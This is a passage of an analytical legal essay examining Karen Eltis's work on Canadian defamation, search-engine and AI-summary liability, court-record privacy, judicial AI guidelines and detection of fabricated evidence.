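The CBC appealed. *Canadian Broadcasting Corporation v Whatcott 2016 SKCA 17* (Canadian Media Lawyers, 2016) explains that the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal upheld the finding of defamation but rejected the finding of malice for lack of evidence. The court also held that the trial judge had no evidence of how widely the report had circulated. A case list from Canadian Media Lawyers (2016) adds that the court reduced the general damages to a nominal $1,000. Eltis says in a footnote that the court reversed only the damages based on malice, which leaves out the reduction in general damages. The omission matters because her argument depends heavily on how far and how fast information spreads online, and the appeal judges wanted proof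 of how far this report had spread.

Eltis says that Elson applied a civil-law framework without knowing it, but he didn't need one. Common-law judges also interpret words and pictures in context, and a defendant who pleads truth has to prove the message that the audience took from them. The flyer was authentic, but the message that Whatcott wanted gay people killed was false, so the flyer's authenticity did not give the CBC a defence.

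*Whatcott* therefore shows that the common law can already deal with selective editing. It is less able to deal with a true statement that gives an accurate but needlessly damaging picture, as in the affair example, or with a search engine that arranges several publishers' true reports into a misleading whole. The surgeon Hugo Guidotti Russo faced the second problem. A test of whether each publisher behaved reasonably would not obviously solve it, since they all may have.

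### Does the test burden speech less?

Eltis argues that her test would restrict expression less than the common law does, because the claimant would have to prove fault. This is right for some speakers, such as a blogger who reports that a landlord ignored a gas leak, relying on a tenant who later refuses to testify. At present the blogger has to prove that the report is true or show responsible communication. Under Eltis's test, the landlord would have to prove that the blogger acted unreasonably.

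But a speaker who can prove the truth would lose protection. Under current law, a woman who publicly names the man who assaulted her has a complete defence to defamation if she can prove the assault. Under contextual reasonableness, he could admit the assault and still argue that a public post was an unreasonable way to reveal it. He would probably lose, but she might have to go through a trial first. Since 2015, Ontario judges have been able to dismiss some lawsuits over public-interest speech early. Strong proof of truth helps a defendant get such a dismissal. A test that depends on all the circumstances would be much harder to apply before trial.

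Eltis's account of online speech increases the risk. She writes that a reasonable person "would not in most circumstances disseminate even true information" online if they expected it to harm someone's reputation. Taken literally, this would cover an honest review of a bad builder and a warning about an abusive coach. Her account is also hard to reconcile with one of her own sources, the Canadian lawyer Robert Danay, who criticised judges for treating the whole internet as a menace and so favouring claimants.

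The claimant doesn't always bear the whole burden of proof in Quebec, either. Canadian Lawyer's *St-Laurent v. Ruel* summarises a dispute over a councillor's public remarks about a colleague, in which one issue was whether the defence had proved that the remarks were both true and in the public interest. A speaker who has to prove both is worse off than one in Ontario, where truth alone is enough. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the formal rule on who must prove fault may protect speakers less than Eltis expects.

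Her proposal gives speakers more protection than the common law when they make a mistake despite taking care, but less when what they say is true. Ontario could get most of the benefit by requiring claimants to prove fault when a statement is false, while keeping truth as a complete defence.

The Law Commission of Ontario did not adopt her test. Its final report, in March 2020, kept truth as a defence and did not recommend a general negligence standard. For online disputes it relied more on procedure, recommending that platforms forward each complaint to the person who wrote the post and take the post down if that person did not respond. This would help people who want an anonymous falsehood removed quickly, but it would do much less for someone harmed by a true post that its author is willing to defend.

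### When a search engine becomes a publisher

Eltis was already writing in 2011 about computer-made reputations and the loss of control over one's image in what she called the age of analytics. Her defamation article describes misleading rankings, as well as search results that mix reliable and false reports until readers can't tell them apart. Old information may also define people by a past they have long since left behind.

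The person who wrote the original page may be anonymous or live abroad, so victims often look for a company to sue. Eltis supports this within limits. She cites *Corriveau c. Canoe inc.* (2010), in which a Quebec court held a news site responsible for failing to remove defamatory comments about a lawyer from a blog it hosted. The blogger had provocatively invited readers to discuss the lawyer's work, and the site had taken responsibility for enforcing its own rules on defamatory content. A search engine is further removed from what people write. In her 2017 paper, Eltis acknowledges a serious concern that it is unfair to hold Google liable when its algorithm may only be displaying harm that already exists online.

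Eltis's model for search engines is *Duffy v. Google* (2015), from the Supreme Court of South Australia. When people searched for Janice Duffy's name, Google displayed extracts from defamatory pages about her, and its autocomplete suggested "psychic stalker". She complained, but Google did not do enough to remove the material. The judge held that Google became a publisher of the extracts and suggestions once it knew about them and failed to act within a reasonable time. He applied the same reasoning to the web pages that Google's results linked to.

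Eltis prefers this approach to the right to be forgotten because a court decides whether the material was defamatory, but that happens only if the dispute reaches court. Google must decide first, soon after the complaint arrives, and it risks damages only if it refuses to remove the link, so removal is its safest course. Eltis criticises European regulation for giving platforms the same incentive to remove too much, but she doesn't explain why *Duffy* would avoid it.

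Australia's highest court has since rejected part of *Duffy*. In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), a Melbourne lawyer had won A$40,000 at trial over a link to a 2004 newspaper article about his arrest on charges that prosecutors later dropped. The High Court ruled for Google by five votes to two, holding that a search engine does not publish an article merely by linking to it in search results. Google had helped people find the article but had not taken part in communicating its contents. In July 2024 New South Wales went further and gave search engines a statutory exemption for automatically generated results, though not for paid ones.

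The court in *Defteros* did not decide what happens when the search engine's own extract is defamatory, so that part of *Duffy* may still apply where no statute displaces it. Similarly, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that a hyperlink alone is not publication but accepted that someone who repeats the defamatory content may be liable. Eltis relies on this exception, which could cover a defamatory extract. But it would not have helped Defteros, whose old criminal charge is the kind of stale information she worries about most. The Canadian privacy complaint over a stayed HIV charge suits that problem better because it required no finding that Google had published anything.

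### A false AI summary about Ashley MacIsaac

The distinction between linking and speaking becomes more important when a search engine writes its own answer. In December 2025 the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's AI Overview, an automatically written summary above the search results, had falsely described him as a sex offender on the national registry, with convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet. A First Nation north of Halifax had confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

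MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* reports that he alleged that AI Overview had a defective design and that Google had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from false answers. He also claimed that Google should have foreseen that others would repeat the accusation. No court ruled on these claims. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that MacIsaac had discontinued the case on July 29.

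Eltis's defamation article predates AI summaries of this kind, so the application of her test to MacIsaac here is not her own. Injury and causation look straightforward, since the First Nation cancelled the concert after reading the summary. Fault is more difficult because MacIsaac would have to prove that Google acted unreasonably, perhaps by publishing criminal allegations about named people without checking that its sources concerned the right person. A judge would want to know how often the system made such mistakes, what Google knew about them and what a better safeguard would have cost, and Google would hold most of that evidence.

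His case would probably have been easier to win under the ordinary common law than under Eltis's reform, even though the reform is intended to protect reputation in a digital age. If a court accepted that Google had published the summary, it would presume the accusation false, and Google would have to establish a defence. He would not have to prove carelessness. Google could argue that no employee wrote or approved the words, but its case would be weaker than in *Defteros* because its own system had composed the accusation and displayed it under Google's name.

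There is still a reasonable argument for requiring fault. No developer can guarantee that a system answering questions about millions of people will never make a mistake, and strict liability might lead companies to block answers about anyone with a controversial past. Requiring proof of negligence would focus the case on precautions a company could take. But to keep the test fair, a court could require the company to explain its safeguards once the claimant has shown that the summary was false and caused harm.

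The notice rule in *Duffy* would not have prevented MacIsaac's loss, because he learned of the summary from the people who were cancelling his concert and could not have complained in time. A rule that starts with the victim's complaint works better for a web page that stays online than for a new answer that software writes for each user.

### Harm from inferences

Companies can also use AI to draw conclusions about people without publishing anything. A lender's software may infer from someone's purchases and address that they are likely to miss payments. If the lender refuses the loan without sharing the prediction, the applicant has no defamation claim, because nobody outside the company received a damaging statement. The applicant may never find out about the prediction.

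Truth is also harder to test. The software's estimate that 30 percent of people with a certain spending pattern miss payments may be correct, and every purchase in the file may be accurate, yet the lender may still misjudge an applicant who would have paid on time. This resembles decontextualization, since the lender judges a whole person by a few facts, but here a new conclusion misleads the lender, rather than an old fact taken out of context.

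Eltis's broader idea of privacy as control over identity covers this harm, though contextual reasonableness, as a test for statements, does not. Quebec law already gives that broader idea some effect. The limits on personal files in article 37 of the Civil Code apply to a lender's records. Quebec's private-sector privacy statute also requires a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing. They can ask for the main reasons behind the decision, have the personal information used in it corrected, and put their case to an employee who can review the result. A lender can avoid these extra duties by having an employee make the final decision, even if that employee nearly always follows the software's advice.

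## Online court records and the use of AI in courts

Courts hold some of the most sensitive records about people, and most of those records are public. A family court file may contain bank statements, home addresses and the names and ages of children, and an injury claim may contain years of medical history. Bailey and Burkell point out in *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication* (2016) that a bank or hospital would have to keep the same information confidential.

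Canadian judges start from the open court principle, which is protected by the constitutional guarantee of free expression. Under this principle, hearings and court records are public unless a strong reason justifies a limit. For most of the principle's history, paper records still had some privacy because finding them took effort, which is known as practical obscurity. Anyone could read a neighbour's divorce file, but they had to know it existed, travel to the courthouse during office hours and ask a clerk for it. Online, they may only need to search for a name. In her McGill lecture in memory of the Supreme Court judge Charles Gonthier, Eltis cites Lee Tien's summary that people used to be private by default and public by effort, and that this has now reversed.

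### The case for putting everything online

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called publicity "the very soul of justice", and the Supreme Court of Canada adopted his reasoning in 1982. Judges can take away someone's liberty, children or home, and they have more reason to be careful when outsiders can check their work. Online records make that check much more powerful because outsiders can compare many cases instead of observing one hearing at a time. For example, a researcher with ten thousand eviction files can see whether one judge evicts tenants twice as often as a colleague.

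Online access is also fairer. Practical obscurity mostly stopped people who lived far from the courthouse or couldn't take a day off work. It did little to stop a company that screens tenants for landlords, since the company could pay someone to copy the files. In *Online Court Records*, Winn (2004) wants limits on what courts post, but still lists round-the-clock access and not having to wait in line among the benefits of the American federal system.

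Peltz-Steele (2014), in *Electronic Court Record Access*, says that neutral rules have been central to American freedom of information policy since the civil rights era. Under a neutral rule, an official decides whether a document is public without considering who wants it or why. Under newer theories of privacy, a use of information is acceptable only if it suits its context. Peltz-Steele argues that these theories are incompatible with neutral rules and so endanger transparency and accountability in the courts. For example, a clerk who is allowed to ask why someone wants a file can turn away a reporter who is investigating the clerk's court.

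American judges have not always been neutral in this sense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to give the press copies of Richard Nixon's White House tapes, which lawyers had already played in open court. Winn notes that the only purpose anyone could cite for releasing the copies was commercial.

### Eltis's reply

Eltis, in *The Judicial System in the Digital Age* (2011), argues that posting court records online without restriction can defeat the purpose of open courts. Searchable records expose litigants and witnesses to humiliation, identity theft and threats. People who expect this will hesitate to sue or testify, and some with good claims will stay away. Openness then reduces the access to justice it was supposed to serve. If she is right, protecting privacy often helps keep courts accessible to the people who need them.

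Eltis's strongest evidence of exposure comes from the United States, where a man named Stewart, arrested for drug trafficking, agreed to testify against his co-defendants. His plea agreement went onto PACER, the federal courts' online records service, and soon appeared on whosarat.com, a website that claimed to have exposed more than 4,300 cooperating witnesses and undercover agents. The co-defendants put the website's material on utility poles and windscreens around his neighbourhood and mailed it to residents.

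The Gonthier lecture uses an Israeli case to show another danger, that a court can lose control of its own records. A man who kept his sexual orientation secret sued a former lover for defamation. The court system automatically posted the documents online, which identified him and discussed his orientation and HIV status. The court later removed these details at his lawyer's request, but by then copies had spread beyond its control. In Eltis's 2011 article, the court also acted too late to help him, but the man had sued a dating site for refusing to delete the former lover's posts. The article concedes that his lawyer was probably partly to blame for realising too late that the court would post the claim.

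Eltis concludes in the lecture that a legal system committed to social justice should put litigants' dignity ahead of the nearly total transparency of classical liberalism. In the article she is more cautious and does not dispute that open courts are paramount. If dignity comes first, a litigant should be able to stay anonymous unless someone shows a need for the name, whereas putting openness first requires the litigant to justify an exception. The second edition of her book, *Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age* (2016), bases its proposals on proportionality, which is closer to the article's position.

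She also argues that a flood of court documents gives only an illusion of transparency, because readers can't tell what is accurate or relevant. This argument is less persuasive. A statement of claim may contain a false allegation, but it is still an accurate record of what someone asked the court to decide, and removing a name doesn't make the allegation more accurate.

### Are people actually deterred?

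Eltis infers from cases, not figures, that online court records deter people from suing. In *J.L. v. A.N.* (2007), for example, a Quebec woman sued a partner for infecting her with a sexually transmitted disease and asked the court to remove details that identified her. The judge refused because this was an ordinary civil claim, not a family dispute, though several legal databases agreed to mask her identity anyway. Eltis thinks other people in the woman's position would now hesitate to sue, for fear that employers, landlords or future partners would find the case.

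That is plausible, but everyone in her examples went to court. The people she worries about leave no court file, so a list of cases can neither confirm nor refute her claim. Researchers could test it better by comparing courts that put their files online with similar courts that did not, to see whether sensitive claims such as sexual assault suits became less common in the first group. They could also ask people who had dropped a claim why they did so. Cost, delay and fear of the other side already keep many people out of court, and online records might deter many more or only a few.

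The evidence for publishing names is no better. Bailey and Burkell, who support open courts in general, reviewed Canadian case law for reasons to publish personal information about parties and witnesses. One common reason is that witnesses tell the truth when the public knows who they are. In experiments, identified informants are more truthful than anonymous ones. But a witness who appears under initials in the published record has usually still testified in front of the judge and the opposing side, and Bailey and Burkell found no research on whether later publicity adds anything. Another is that publicity may bring forward someone who can contradict a witness, which Bailey and Burkell accept could happen, but only in unusual circumstances. Some judges have also said that people who choose to sue must accept scrutiny, but defendants don't choose to be sued, and many plaintiffs have no other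 way to enforce their rights.

Bailey and Burkell propose making this personal information confidential by default in online civil records. Readers could still follow a judge's reasoning without knowing that the plaintiff was a particular dental assistant in Sudbury. But Bailey and Burkell too quickly dismiss the argument that publishing names helps expose biased judges. They answer that conflict-of-interest rules already stop judges from hearing relatives' cases, but people outside the court need to be able to notice when a judge breaks them. Anonymous records could also hide the fact that twenty customers have sued the same builder. Courts could reduce both problems by giving full names to journalists and researchers on request, but officials would then have to decide who qualified, and Peltz-Steele fears giving them that discretion.

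Canada already has a modest substitute for practical obscurity. CanLII, a free database of Canadian judgments, keeps search engines from indexing them, so a Google search for someone's name should not bring up their case. A Romanian website got around this by republishing the judgments, and charged people to remove them until the Federal Court ordered it to stop in 2017. In *Digitalizing our courts*, a CBA National Magazine interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, Eltis discussed the website and recommended that courts anonymise more decisions, as Belgium does, and disclose only the personal information they need to. She had earlier cited research by the American law professor Paul Ohm, in the Gonthier lecture, as showing that anonymisation no longer works. In the interview she compared it to a password, which is worth having even if a skilled hacker can get past it.

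### Anonymity for a bullied teenager

Eltis's argument had some success at the Supreme Court of Canada in *A.B. v. Bragg Communications Inc* (2012). In March 2010 a 15-year-old girl in Nova Scotia found a fake Facebook profile with her photograph, a slightly altered version of her name and sexually explicit references, according to Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Grants Enhanced Access to Justice for Victims of Cyberbullies* (2012). Her father asked a court to make the internet provider identify whoever had created the profile, so that she could sue for defamation. He also asked the court to let her appear only as A.B. and to ban publication of the profile's contents.

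The Nova Scotia courts refused both requests for privacy because she had not proved that publicity would cause her specific harm. The province's Court of Appeal suggested that the public might praise her courage if she won under her own name.

The Supreme Court asked whether each restriction was necessary to protect an important legal interest and whether it limited free expression as little as possible. If no milder measure would work, a judge then had to weigh the restriction's benefits against the harm to openness. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for a unanimous Court that judges can find harm "by applying reason and logic" when they have no direct evidence of it, as quoted in TheCourt.ca's *Privacy trumps the press*. The Court therefore let the girl use initials. It refused to ban publication of the rest of the profile because nobody could identify her from it.

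Abella cited Eltis's 2011 article, along with one by Carole Lucock and Michael Yeo, when she wrote that the girl was asking for protection from the humiliation of sexualised bullying online, not just privacy in general. Eltis said in the pandemic interview that the Court had recognised a problem of access as well as privacy, since vulnerable people may not come to court if their details will end up on the internet. This is a fair reading. Abella also relied on research suggesting that naming child victims in the media can discourage later disclosures. That research is better evidence of deterrence than anything in Eltis's article.

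But the research and the ruling both concerned children. Fasken (2012), a Canadian law firm, observed that the ruling left open whether an adult who suffered similar bullying would get the same protection.

### The Sherman murders and the dignity threshold

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the privacy of adults in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). Barry and Honey Sherman, a prominent Toronto couple, died in their home in December 2017, and police treated the deaths as murders. A judge sealed the probate files, which showed who would inherit, after the trustees of the estates said they feared for the privacy and safety of the people named. Kevin Donovan, a *Toronto Star* reporter, and his newspaper challenged the sealing orders, and the Ontario Court of Appeal lifted them. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the files should be open.

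Anyone who wants a judge to limit openness now has to prove three things:

- Openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest.
- The order is necessary because no reasonable alternative would prevent that risk.
- The order's benefits outweigh its negative effects.

Justice Nicholas Kasirer, who wrote the judgment, thought a general interest in privacy was too broad for this test, since almost every lawsuit intrudes on someone's privacy. But he accepted dignity as an important public interest and defined it as the ability to present core aspects of oneself to others in a considered and controlled way. This definition is very close to Eltis's idea of privacy as control over identity. Kasirer cited her book, along with work by two other scholars, for the link between losing control of personal information and losing dignity.

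Kasirer then set a high threshold. The information must reveal something so intimate that publishing it would strike at the person's "biographical core". Embarrassment or distress is not usually enough. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada recognizes privacy as a ground for sealing orders* gives sexual orientation and potentially stigmatising medical information as likely examples of such intimate details. Nothing in the Sherman files was that private. The claim about safety also failed, because the trustees had inferred a danger to the people named from little more than the deaths themselves. Even if the risk to privacy had been serious, Kasirer thought a publication ban would probably have been enough.

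The Court therefore adopted much of Eltis's definition of dignity but not the priority her lecture gives it. Openness is still the default, and the person seeking privacy has to justify an exception. A judge can refuse an order protecting even intimate information if that information is central to the case. Canadian Lawyer's *Sealing orders lifted in Sherman Estate files* quotes Kasirer's view that the interest in airing such information "may well overcome" the concern for privacy.

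Some of the people Eltis writes about would probably win under this test. The Israeli man and the woman in *J.L. v. A.N.* would have a good case for anonymity because their files discussed their sexual health. Al Telbani, a Concordia University student who challenged his inclusion on Canada's no-fly list, would have more difficulty. The court published his personal information although he had asked for anonymity, while the government refused to show him its evidence against him. Eltis reasonably finds this incongruous. But an accusation that someone threatens aviation security, however damaging, is not obviously intimate, and it was the subject of his whole case.

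The test partly accounts for the loss of practical obscurity, since judges can consider how widely the information will likely spread. It does less about timing, because a litigant still has to ask for an order, and both the Israeli man and the woman in *J.L.* asked late. Someone without a lawyer may not know that such orders exist. The default that Bailey and Burkell propose would protect these people automatically, but it would reverse the presumption that the Court had just reaffirmed.

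### Guidelines for judges who use AI

Eltis and Martin Felsky, a technology lawyer, wrote the *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024) for the Canadian Judicial Council, the body of senior judges that oversees federally appointed judges. Under the guidelines, judges remain solely responsible for their decisions and may not delegate them to a computer program, just as they may not delegate them to a law clerk. Courts that adopt an AI tool should consider privacy law and hold the tool to strict information security standards. The tool should also be able to explain its output in terms people can understand.

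The security concern follows from Eltis's earlier work on courts losing control of their records. In the pandemic interview, she warned that courts were relying, under unclear rules, on private cloud services whose providers often stored data outside Canada. A judge could create the same problem by pasting a sealed affidavit into a commercial chatbot.

The rule on responsibility is harder to apply than it looks, because a ban on delegating decisions does not settle how much of the file a judge must read personally. If a program summarises 800 pages of evidence and the judge reads only the summary, the judge still makes and signs the decision, but the summary determines which facts the judge sees.

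According to the University of Ottawa, one of the world's first decisions on the use of AI by judicial decision-makers cited the guidelines. The university does not name the decision, and a citation alone does not show that the guidelines affected the outcome.

Eltis has said less about whether software should decide cases itself. In the interview, she said people were already discussing this before the pandemic because of court backlogs, but she did not say which cases she would hand over to software. She said criminal cases need separate treatment because technology can worsen existing problems of due process and equality there.

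### Detecting fake evidence

AI can also produce evidence that courts have to judge. Eltis belongs to a team that is building a tool to detect fabricated images, recordings and documents. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) set up the two-year project in 2025 and describes it in *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo direct the project. The other members besides Eltis are Yuntian Deng, Mathias Lécuyer, Vered Shwartz and Jacquelyn Burkell, who wrote the court records article with Bailey. The project has $700,000 in funding, and the team plans to make the tool free and open source. Eltis told the University of Ottawa that recent cases, some of them Canadian, show an urgent need to act to preserve public trust in the courts.

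In an interview with Wilbur (2026) for *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework to spot AI-generated evidence*, Grossman explains that the main difficulty arises when the parties disagree about whether evidence is real. When both sides agree that someone used AI, for example to enhance a blurry video, a judge can ask about the software's error rate and possible bias, as with other technical evidence. A recording that one parent in a custody dispute calls genuine and the other calls fake is harder to assess, and few family courts can bring in an expert every time this happens.

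In March 2026 the team was still assembling its training data, which pair real documents and images with closely matched fakes. The team planned to invite outsiders to try to fool the tool. It also planned for the tool to give a confidence score and point to anomalies, such as odd shadows or inconsistent time stamps. CIFAR's description of the project includes no test results.

Even an accurate detector could mislead a court if fakes are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recordings are fake, and the tool catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine recordings. It would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine recordings, so a judge who treated every flag as proof would reject nearly three genuine recordings for each fake. CIFAR says the tool should support human judgment, not replace it. But a parent without a lawyer might not be able to afford an expert to show that the tool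 had wrongly flagged a genuine recording.
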